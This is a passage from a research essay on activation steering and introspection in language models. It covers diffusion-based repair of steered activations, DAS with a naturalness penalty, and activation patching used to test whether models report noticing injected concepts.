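*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* repairs the state after steering, using a diffusion model (the kind of network that generates images by removing noise) trained on a language model's activations. The method adds some noise to the steered activation, then uses the diffusion model to remove it. This yields a more natural activation that should still carry the concept. Grant and colleagues instead train DAS with an added penalty for states that differ from natural ones, which reduced the divergence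 in a 7-billion-parameter model without lowering accuracy. But DAS needs examples of the right answer after each intervention, and nobody knows the right answer for a model steered toward a concept such as bread.

Researchers developed these methods to control or explain behavior, and judge them by effect, fluency or accuracy. Apparently nobody has yet asked a model steered with one of them whether it notices anything. The diffusion method would allow a particularly clear test. A researcher could inject "bread" twice, once with the repair and once without. If the repair left the concept in place but stopped the reports, the model had probably been responding to the state being abnormal. If the reports continued, that explanation would be much less plausible.

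Swapping in natural activations has come closer to a test of self-report. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) asks a model how it has changed, starts its answer with "I became slightly", and compares the scores for "safer" and "riskier". The researchers then replace one activation with the activation from a "donor" run, which has its own score, and calculate how far the answer moves towards the donor's:

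R = (patched score − target score) / (donor score − target score)

If the target scores −2, the donor +2 and the patched run 0, then R is 0.5. A yes-bias cannot affect this score, and no vector is multiplied beyond its natural size. But the method tests which activations carry the answer, not whether the model notices the swap.

vgel's borrowed cache did ask that, and there the unrelated questions moved at least as far as the detection question. A swapped activation is natural in itself and abnormal only in its context, as when a model reading about the weather receives a state from a text about bread. This is the case that would show whether a model compares its state with what the conversation explains, as Lindsey's proposed anomaly detector would have to. The difficulty is getting such a small change to register at all. In Shih and colleagues' two tasks, swapping in a natural activation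 at one layer had almost no effect on the answer, and swapping it in at every later layer as well replaces most of the computation that was supposed to notice.
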